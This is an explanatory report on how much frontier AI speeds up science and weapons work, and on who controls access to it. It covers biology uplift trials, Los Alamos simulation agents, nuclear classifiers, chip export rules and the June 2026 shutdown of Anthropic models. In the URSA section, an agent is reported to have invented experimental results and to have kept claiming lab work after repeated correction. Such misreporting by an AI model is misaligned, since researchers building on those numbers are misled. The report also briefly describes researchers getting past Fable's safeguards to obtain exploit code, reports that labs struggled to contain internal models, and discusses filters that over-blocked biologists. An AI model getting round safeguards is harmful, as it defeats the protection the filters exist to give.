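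One trial compared 153 novices working with and without help from AI models in a real laboratory (Hong et al., *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is much better evidence than a collection of success stories, but it covers beginners using models that are now well over a year old, so it cannot show what an experienced biologist would gain from a late-2026 model.

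AI could speed up laboratory work by shortening the planning or by reducing the number of experiments needed. A chemist might spend two weeks planning and then test 20 compounds, one per week, to find the one that works. If a model reduces the planning to a day, the project shrinks from 22 weeks to a little over 20. If the model also ranks the compounds well enough that the right one is among the first five, the project takes about five weeks, even though each test still takes a week.

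The Teller-Ulam design also reduced the computing Los Alamos had to do, but ENIAC could not have suggested it. A frontier model might suggest a better experiment, but choosing one takes the kind of judgement that METR found weak in its tests of models. A trial could measure this benefit better by counting the experiments a laboratory needed with and without a model than by timing its paperwork.

### What research now waits for

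AI has already shortened some delays. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help, and one team has stopped holding support sessions because so few people came. But as agents take over some tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the ones agents cannot do. In the six months to July, OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. People still decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write.

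Computing power limits AI research because researchers have to test new ideas on large numbers of processors. An episode at OpenAI in August suggests how scarce processors are. The company restricted where its researchers could run experiments with Astra, its newest type of model, and within a week the computing power used for those experiments fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the processors, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting.

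Economists and AI researchers disagree about how soon this shortage will slow progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that research at Anthropic could not have become twice as fast if computing power were already a severe bottleneck. This seems right if METR's estimate is correct. But Davidson thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later, when agents produce ideas faster than anyone can test them. Some new methods may also work only in very large training runs, which need a lot of computing power however fast agents think.

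In mathematics, computers can now do much of the checking, so human understanding has become the slower step. Alpöge and Claude drafted an explanation of the Riemann proof in ordinary prose, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and Alpöge did not publish it. Someone reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it. Maier writes that as of 23 November, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof.

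Progress since then has been mixed. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it passed all his checks the next day. He is also writing a guide for human readers with the help of three companies' models. The guide's 22 November version, which had 265 pages, reduced the problem to thirteen statements in classical terms but did not yet prove any of them outright.

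Mathematicians can now rely on the thousands of published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, even if they don't understand why it is true. But someone has to understand the proof's ideas to apply them to another problem, unless a model does that work too. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler.

The organizers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, think AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the work. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* describes a limit of five submissions per author and a required video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so people who submit work they don't understand risk their reputations. Authors and reviewers may still use AI.

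Despite the limit, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Even if AI wrote every paper in an afternoon, reviewers would still have to decide which deserved other scientists' time.

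## What do frontier models contribute to weapons work?

American weapons laboratories now run commercial frontier models on classified computers, but they have not published how much time this saves in designing warheads. There is better evidence about people working without government support, at least in biology, where models from mid-2025 gave beginners little measurable help. Even a perfect model would not give such people the material for a nuclear bomb.

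### A model in a briefcase

In May 2025 OpenAI staff came to Los Alamos with armed guards, carrying the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Joshua Keating describes the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). The weights, which OpenAI keeps secret, are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever has a copy can run the model. In 1950, by contrast, Los Alamos had taken a secret problem to IBM's computer in Manhattan.

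The laboratory installed o3 on Venado, one of its supercomputers, and moved Venado to a classified network so that staff could use it for weapons research. In late August the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories for the Energy Department, announced that the model was running on the classified network (NNSA, 2025).

NNSA specialists had already been testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret setting since April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They wanted to know whether the model would give the public dangerous nuclear information. Venado's model, by contrast, is meant to help people authorized to work on weapons.

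Scientists at Livermore and Sandia also use Venado, typing questions at their desks much as other people do with a public chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised how quickly people became dependent on it. This is weak evidence of uplift, because people can come to rely on a tool that saves them little time.

Moving Venado to the secret network cut off several civilian research projects that had been using it. This was one reason Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and one for less secret science. Keating expected them to start operating in summer 2026, but in mid-July NNSA (2026) was still describing them as planned.

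Many accounts blur the difference between the model and the supercomputer it runs on. Grider told Keating that his colleagues could give a simulated weapon a fault and then "blow it up 1000 different ways". They would do this with physics programs of the kind the laboratories have written since the 1940s. A language model can help to write such programs, suggest materials to test, or look for patterns in the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests. Mike Lang, who runs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested that AI could help find explosives that are safer to handle and parts that are cheaper to make. These are hopes, and Keating's article gives no example of a weapon that has changed because of AI.

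### Agents that run simulations

The laboratories have published results for agents that run physics simulations. The best documented of these agents is URSA, a Los Alamos system built from OpenAI's models (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025). One part writes a plan, and a second criticises it until it is good enough. Another part writes programs, runs them, reads the error messages and tries again. For harder questions, one copy of the model proposes an answer, a second looks for flaws, and a third takes the role of a rival trying to defeat it.

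The researchers tested URSA on the design of a fuel capsule for a laser fusion experiment. The agent proposed a design, simulated it and used the result to try to improve it. It found a nearly optimal design in fewer than ten simulations, while a standard statistical search needed at least 47 to do as well. This test used a fairly simple program, but detailed simulations can take days. If each took one day, running ten instead of 47 would save more than five weeks.

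That comparison probably makes URSA look better than it should. The researchers gave the agent a published paper on similar capsules and told it roughly what result to aim for, while the statistical search began with designs from across the whole range of possibilities. Some of URSA's advantage must have come from knowing the literature, which a human designer would also know. To measure the uplift for a weapons laboratory, the researchers would have to compare a designer who has URSA with an equally good designer who doesn't.

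URSA also made up results. When the researchers asked it to find useful metal alloys, it planned to make and test samples, then reported that it had done so with excellent results, although it had no laboratory. The researchers told it repeatedly, and with growing insistence, that it could not do physical experiments, but it kept claiming to have done them. On another occasion, when the link to the fusion program was broken, the agent invented plausible results and a best design.

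These errors are dangerous in a long project because later steps may build on the invented numbers. In Shanghai in 1965, Chinese physicists checked their unreliable computer's results by hand. Grosskopf and colleagues similarly recommend that people be able to reproduce an agent's results, and that something other than the model record the agent's actions. The models they used date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may invent fewer numbers.

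Other groups have since built similar systems. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos that divides the work among specialized agents, including one that manages jobs on the supercomputer. An earlier paper, *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025), applies the system to laser fusion. Its agents run many slow simulations and use the results to train a fast approximation that can replace the slow program. Los Alamos has also extended URSA to simulations of individual atoms, in *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (2026).

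Los Alamos released URSA's code to the public. It made a similar choice in 1949, when its scientists published the Monte Carlo method and kept the nuclear data secret.

### Seven times faster than what?

In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle rather than a weapon, which its laboratories had designed with the help of AI and partly 3D-printed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* explains that it measures the heat and vibration a warhead would experience on the way to its target. NNSA said that development was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing.

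The laboratories designed and built the vehicle between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the trade magazine Aerospace Testing International. If those six months were seven times faster than the traditional route, that route would have taken three and a half years. NNSA did not say which earlier project it used for the comparison, or whether that project had produced something comparable. At least one of the two drop tests in May used a half-scale version.

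The figure also combines the effects of AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. Suppose 3D printing alone would have cut the job from 42 months to 12. AI and the supercomputers would then have only halved the time, from 12 months to six. A showcase project may also get the best staff and quick decisions, which would speed up the work whatever tools it used.

Aires Tide was the first product of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the programme and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, or about 7% growth a year. It has published 26 challenges, and Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven that focus on nuclear weapons and national security. Some of these concern protection, such as detecting smuggled nuclear material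 or tracing its origin. Others would organize old test records, help run experiments, and speed up the handover from weapons designers to manufacturers.

The list is better evidence of priorities than of new work. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* notes that most of the challenges come from projects the laboratories already had. More than seven of them may matter for weapons, however. The campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs argues that Livermore's Genesis projects in basic science and energy may strengthen the staff, buildings and computers that the laboratory's weapons programme also uses. The history of MANIAC supports this, since the same machine was used for Fermi's pion research and for the hydrogen bomb. But shared equipment does not show how much the weapons programme gains.

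NNSA has announced plans for AI, but none of the three documents described here reports a result. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA head Brandon Williams (2026) writes that the Genesis computers will improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production. He also wants the laboratories to devise new weapons beyond the current official programme. In *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the Department of Energy promises versions of frontier models tuned for the department and NNSA. In another announcement, NNSA asked companies and universities to help develop "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering, with replies due in January 2026.

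Nobody outside the laboratories can say whether warhead design has become faster, or by how much. A table like Carson Mark's of implosion calculations would settle the question, but the public had to wait twenty years to read his.

AI may speed up the development of whole weapons less than it speeds up calculations. Williams says it takes years to develop a warhead. Los Alamos has only recently gone back to making plutonium cores, and that work includes casting metal, which a language model cannot do. The Genesis challenges on production and safety planning suggest that officials attribute much of the delay to those stages. AI might still shorten them, for example by drafting safety documents, but simulation agents would help little.

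### How an uplift trial works

A group without a state has no El Capitan, no test records and no colleagues with forty years of experience. The usual worry is that a model could make up for some of this by teaching and advising. Researchers can test part of that idea with a randomized trial:

1. They recruit people of similar ability and give them all the same goal.
2. They assign each person at random to a group with AI models or a group without them. If people chose for themselves, the most determined might all choose the models, and their determination would look like uplift.
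3. Both groups keep their other resources, such as the internet, so that the difference between them measures what the models add.
4. Assessors score the work without knowing which group produced it, so that their expectations cannot affect the scores.

In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, came to the laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, while the other had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

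The main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

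The main result did not differ significantly between the groups, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. If the models had doubled a beginner's odds of success, about nine or ten people in the AI group would have finished, compared with five in the other group. A trial of this size would have detected that difference only about 36% of the time.

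Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People who had them finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and as a group they got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.6. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It still helps rule out very large effects, at least for these models and users.

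The participants' experience helps explain the modest benefit. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the harder task of assembling DNA they often named the wrong DNA sequences or chemicals, and a beginner could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling a sample is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without models grew more convinced that having one would have helped.

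### Experts and newer models

An expert might gain more than a beginner, because an expert knows what to ask and can recognize a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this and point to demonstrations in which AI systems sped up trained researchers' work, though demonstrations rarely show what the same people would have done without AI. Experts can also gain speed, which a test that records only success or failure would not measure. Someone who could already complete all five tasks would score the same with a model, even if the work took half as long.

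The other gap is the almost six months between the end of the trial, on 22 August 2025, and the paper's publication on 18 February 2026. At the latest rate of growth in METR's time horizons, models can handle tasks about three times as long after six months, though they may be improving more slowly in biology than in software. Even so, when a trial takes eight weeks in the laboratory and months to analyse, companies will usually have replaced the models it tested by the time the results are published.

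AI companies therefore rely on quicker tests and compare the results with thresholds set in advance. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with new kinds. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

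The first of these judgements can be consistent with the trial. Opus 5.5 is more than a year newer than most of the models the beginners used. A company can also treat a threshold as reached because it cannot rule out the danger, which is a lower standard of proof than a significant result in a trial. That lower standard is reasonable when the possible harm is so large.

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but he doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. A jump can follow from steady progress if, for example, a project has ten steps that must all go right and a model gradually becomes more reliable at each one.

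| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Between the first row and the third, the model's success rate on each step rises by 15 percentage points, but its chance of finishing the project rises more than fivefold. A company that tested only whole projects might see repeated failures and then, one or two models later, mostly successes. Testing separate steps would give earlier warning, which is a good reason to record partial progress as Hong and colleagues did. Such tests would not help if a new model found a different route with fewer steps, much as the Teller-Ulam design bypassed the calculation that had held up the Super.

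### Why material matters more than information

Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing uranium and plutonium. According to Vox, the physicist Niels Bohr had doubted that the United States could build an atomic bomb without turning the whole country into a factory, and when he saw Los Alamos, he felt that the Americans had done just that. The factories were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. Producing the material still takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, and governments guard existing stocks.

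Information was already a smaller obstacle before AI. The Energy Department judged in 1998 that personal computers were adequate for the simple weapons a new nuclear state could make. A shortage of material limits what a model can add. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a group has one chance in 1,000 of obtaining enough nuclear material and, if it does, one chance in ten of making a working weapon. Its overall chance is one in 10,000. An adviser that removed every design problem would raise this to one in 1,000, and raising it further would require a better chance of obtaining material.

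A tenfold increase would still matter, and for a group that had stolen material, the adviser's help would determine whether it succeeded. This is a reason to keep weapons information secret even though material is the bottleneck. Material is also less of a limit for a government, which can build plants and employ engineers. A model might speed up that engineering, though construction would still take time and foreign intelligence services could notice it.

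Biological weapons don't require a plant like Oak Ridge, because living things reproduce, so a small sample can become a large one, and thousands of ordinary laboratories already own the basic equipment for medicine and research. Skill therefore matters more, and a model can at least try to teach it. Suppose another group has an even chance of getting supplies but only one chance in 1,000 of having the necessary skill, so its overall chance is one in 2,000. A model that made the group ten times more likely to have the skill would raise the overall chance to one in 200, and a better model could raise it much further before supplies became the limit.

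It is uncertain how much protection the need for hands-on skill gives. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from an experienced colleague, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Almost nobody completed the later tasks. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. A beginner working alone would have to obtain a laboratory and materials, which the researchers supplied, and combine the tasks into one continuous process.

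Lack of skill may become less of a barrier as machines take over laboratory work. Staff at Los Alamos told Keating that AI was starting to do physical experiments that junior researchers used to do, and the Genesis Mission includes plans for automated experiments. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who once worked at Livermore, told Scientific American that faster government-funded science could produce dangerous knowledge, for instance in synthetic biology. He suggested spending some of the programme's money on countermeasures and protecting the results from hackers.

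## Who controls access to frontier models, and what is withheld?

The US government controls exports of the advanced chips that frontier models run on. The company that trains a model makes most of the later decisions, including who may use the model and which requests it refuses. But the companies' authority is less secure than it looks. In June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models three days after their release.

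| Layer | What someone can withhold | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The computing power to train and run models | The US government |
| Weights | A copy of the model | The company that trained it |
| Service | Use of the model on the company's computers | The company, unless the government intervenes |
| User | Abilities that the public does not get | The company, with government involvement in biology |
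| Answer | Responses to particular requests | The company, with government advice on nuclear weapons |

In the 1940s, by contrast, the main controls on bomb calculations were secret data and clearances for the people who saw them.

### Chips for rent

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

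"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 of these chips. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one. Faster chips will make the fixed threshold outdated, as happened with the MTOPS limits of the 1990s.

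The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies long after it bought the chips. Centres already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule may be easier to enforce than those of the 1990s, because a data centre has a continuing contract with its customer, while a computer maker could lose track of a machine after delivery. But the operator still has to find out who really owns the customer.

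Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to an announcement by BIS (2026), the export control bureau. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

It is too early to measure the rule's effect. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these chips entirely. This is a worst-case forecast, and the rule still allows use below the threshold or under licence.

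### Weights can be stolen, published or imitated

A model's weights are much easier to move than the chips it runs on. OpenAI took o3's weights to Los Alamos in briefcases, and a thief could copy a model's weights over a network. The thief could then run the model without the company's account checks or filters, which work only on the company's own computers.

The US government created an export category for model weights in January 2025. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule that created the category, and it formally removed the category in the chip rule of November 2026. Companies that keep their weights secret, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are therefore mostly responsible for protecting them.

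Other companies publish their models' weights so that anyone can run them. The best open models are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. Their developers can't withdraw a model if it turns out to be dangerous, because other people already have copies. Open models also limit what a more cautious company can achieve. If they trail by six months, a company that blocks a dangerous ability in its own model gives others roughly six months to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws the model can find.

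Distillation lets a developer gain some of a closed model's abilities without getting its weights. The developer sends the model many requests and trains another model to imitate the answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a list price of $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would therefore cost $40,000, so price alone will not stop a large company from doing this.

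On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

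The more important disagreement is over how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither gave a measurement. The second view seems more likely because Chinese companies also employ skilled researchers and use large numbers of chips, but distillation could still account for a good part of their progress.

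The companies have responded with technical measures. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and that the company has closed off one well-known technique for new customers. It argues that distillation is also a safety risk, because the resulting model may have the same abilities without adequate safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its products.

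### The shutdown of June 2026

A closed model runs on computers that the company controls, so the company can switch it off. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

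The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. One of these models was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, over which the US government had no such control.

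This argument is about uplift, which is the right thing to measure, but Anthropic was judging its own product. The argument also covers only what the Amazon researchers reported, and officials who had just learned of one way around the safeguards could reasonably have worried about others.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

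Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, so that officials could test them and their safeguards before a broad release. The promise was voluntary, but the company made it just after the government had shown that it could shut down a product. Anthropic asked for strong regulation of all developers and for a transparent process for government decisions about releases.

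### One model with two sets of rules

Staged access means giving vetted users capabilities that are withheld from the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but organizations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards block a request, an older, less capable model from Anthropic's Opus series usually answers it. The table gives the rules Anthropic described for version 5.1.

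| Request | Fable | Mythos, for approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Most coding, mathematics and writing | Answers | Answers |
| Finding flaws in software | Answers | Answers |
| Writing code to exploit a flaw | Passes to an Opus model | Fewer limits, for defensive security work |
| Everyday questions about health and biology | Usually answers | Answers |
| Research and development in the life sciences | Passes to an Opus model | Fewer limits, for professional research |

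Anthropic runs separate vetting programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Approval under the life sciences programme relaxes only the safeguards that affect that work. Anthropic developed this programme and enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only American organizations could use it, and Anthropic was discussing wider access with the government.

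OpenAI has a similar scheme for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI looks at how they are governed and at their safety record, including their biosafety and security controls. Clearances under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, were for individuals. An institution may have good controls even if one of its researchers is not trustworthy.

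Staged access gives a developer more control than the old system for distributing weapons laboratories' programs did. Unlike a buyer of Livermore's DYNA3D, a Mythos user never receives a copy to pass on, and Anthropic can end that user's access. The company also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, although it is introducing a system that leaves large customers' data on their own infrastructure.

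Access restrictions can be brief. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organizations use a Mythos model because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. It released a public version with safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### A filter for nuclear questions

Companies control individual answers partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort requests and responses into harmless and potentially dangerous ones. Anthropic compares them to the spam filter in an email inbox. In August 2025, the company announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the Energy Department's laboratories.

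NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's models and drew up a list of warning signs, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier. To test it, the company generated more than 300 artificial requests, some worrying and some harmless. It avoided real conversations to protect users' privacy, a spokesperson said in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled the requests correctly.

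Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing, which would mean about 12 mistakes in 300 requests. But accuracy counts both missed dangers and false alarms, and false alarms matter more when real dangers are rare. Suppose people have a million conversations about nuclear subjects, mostly about power stations, history and homework, and only 100 are dangerous. If the classifier misjudges 4% of the dangerous conversations and 4% of the harmless ones, it will catch 96 dangerous conversations and flag about 40,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 420 will be right.

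If all the mistakes in the test were missed dangers, the false-alarm rate might be far lower. But 300 requests are too few to establish a very low rate. Suppose 150 of them were harmless and the classifier flagged none. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would still have about a 5% chance of that result, since 0.98^150 is 0.048. A 2% rate would mean 20,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. Real conversations are therefore a better test, and Anthropic says early results from them suggested the classifier worked well.

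Anthropic runs the chatbot, but it needed NNSA's knowledge of which questions are dangerous because it could not safely have worked out the list alone. Neither organization can easily tell from a conversation whether the user is a legitimate nuclear researcher, which is one reason to vet users as well as their questions.

### What the filters cost researchers

A stricter classifier misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately includes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

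That average understated the effect on biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Biologists could hardly use it for work, although a programmer might never have noticed the filter. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers.

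The company defended the broad filter by saying that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Fable still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional biologists and drug developers had to use Opus models or wait for approval.

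Useful and dangerous biology are often hard to separate. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the organism it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to cause harm, and worried that such people would present their work as ordinary research. A filter that allowed everything resembling medicine would therefore let some of them through.

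One of Anthropic's experiments suggests what blocked researchers lose. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, a first step in developing many drugs, and outside laboratories tested them. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. A laboratory that needed five working designs could expect to test about ten from Mythos, or 33 to 50 at the usual rate.

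A blocked researcher may not lose all of that benefit. In a later test of protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%, so a model below the top tier had most of the ability. But Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 without its safeguards, and Fable passes biology requests to the older Opus 5. A blocked researcher therefore loses the difference between what Mythos can do and what Opus 5 is allowed to do, which neither score measures.

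Outside the restricted subjects, the filters seem to have little effect on performance. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a general test of scientific research tasks, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. OpenAI accepts that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. In practice, their access depends on how quickly a company approves applications and whether it accepts people at small or foreign institutions.

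### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. It also reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and that some staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

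Keeping the models internal would deny the public access, but the company's own researchers could still use them, including to build stronger models. The company would decide who used them and for what, with little outside control. Anthropic's promise of early government access may not help, because it applies to testing before a broad release. The company told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

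In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would regulate work inside AI laboratories. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

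A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October, gives that criticism some support. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under that standard, the government would probably have struggled to justify suspending Fable in June on the evidence that Anthropic later described. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Amodei's November plan would give the government more power than the leaked bill would, so it is hard to dismiss the plan as purely self-serving.

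The Trump administration has been much more willing to restrict foreign access than to regulate what American companies build. On 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. The Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which makes a broader AI law more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature.

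## Is AI more like the bomb, or like the computer that helped design it?

People who disagree about access to frontier models often disagree about what to compare them with. Writers have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one. The main alternative is to compare AI with a general technology, like electricity or computing. The choice matters because governments restrict access to weapons, but they mostly let people buy electricity and computers, and regulate particular uses instead.

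### AI as a strategic weapon

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as AI that equals or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

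The proposal assumes that AGI would give its first owner a large advantage, that China might get there first, and that a concentrated government programme would speed up its development. History bears most directly on the last assumption. In their 2019 essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina point out that physicists had worked out the principles of fission before the project began in 1942. The remaining work was mostly engineering, with a clear goal. They argued that nobody understood intelligence that well, and that there was no agreement on how to recognize AGI.

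Parts of their essay are out of date. They doubted that any AI project would get funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion (about $30 billion in 2019 money), but several companies now spend more than that in a year. Developers have also kept making models more capable without a theory of intelligence. The history of the hydrogen bomb still gives the essay some support. A crash programme in 1947 would probably have pursued the Super, a design Los Alamos later abandoned. A single government AGI project could likewise pick the wrong method, while competing companies can try several.

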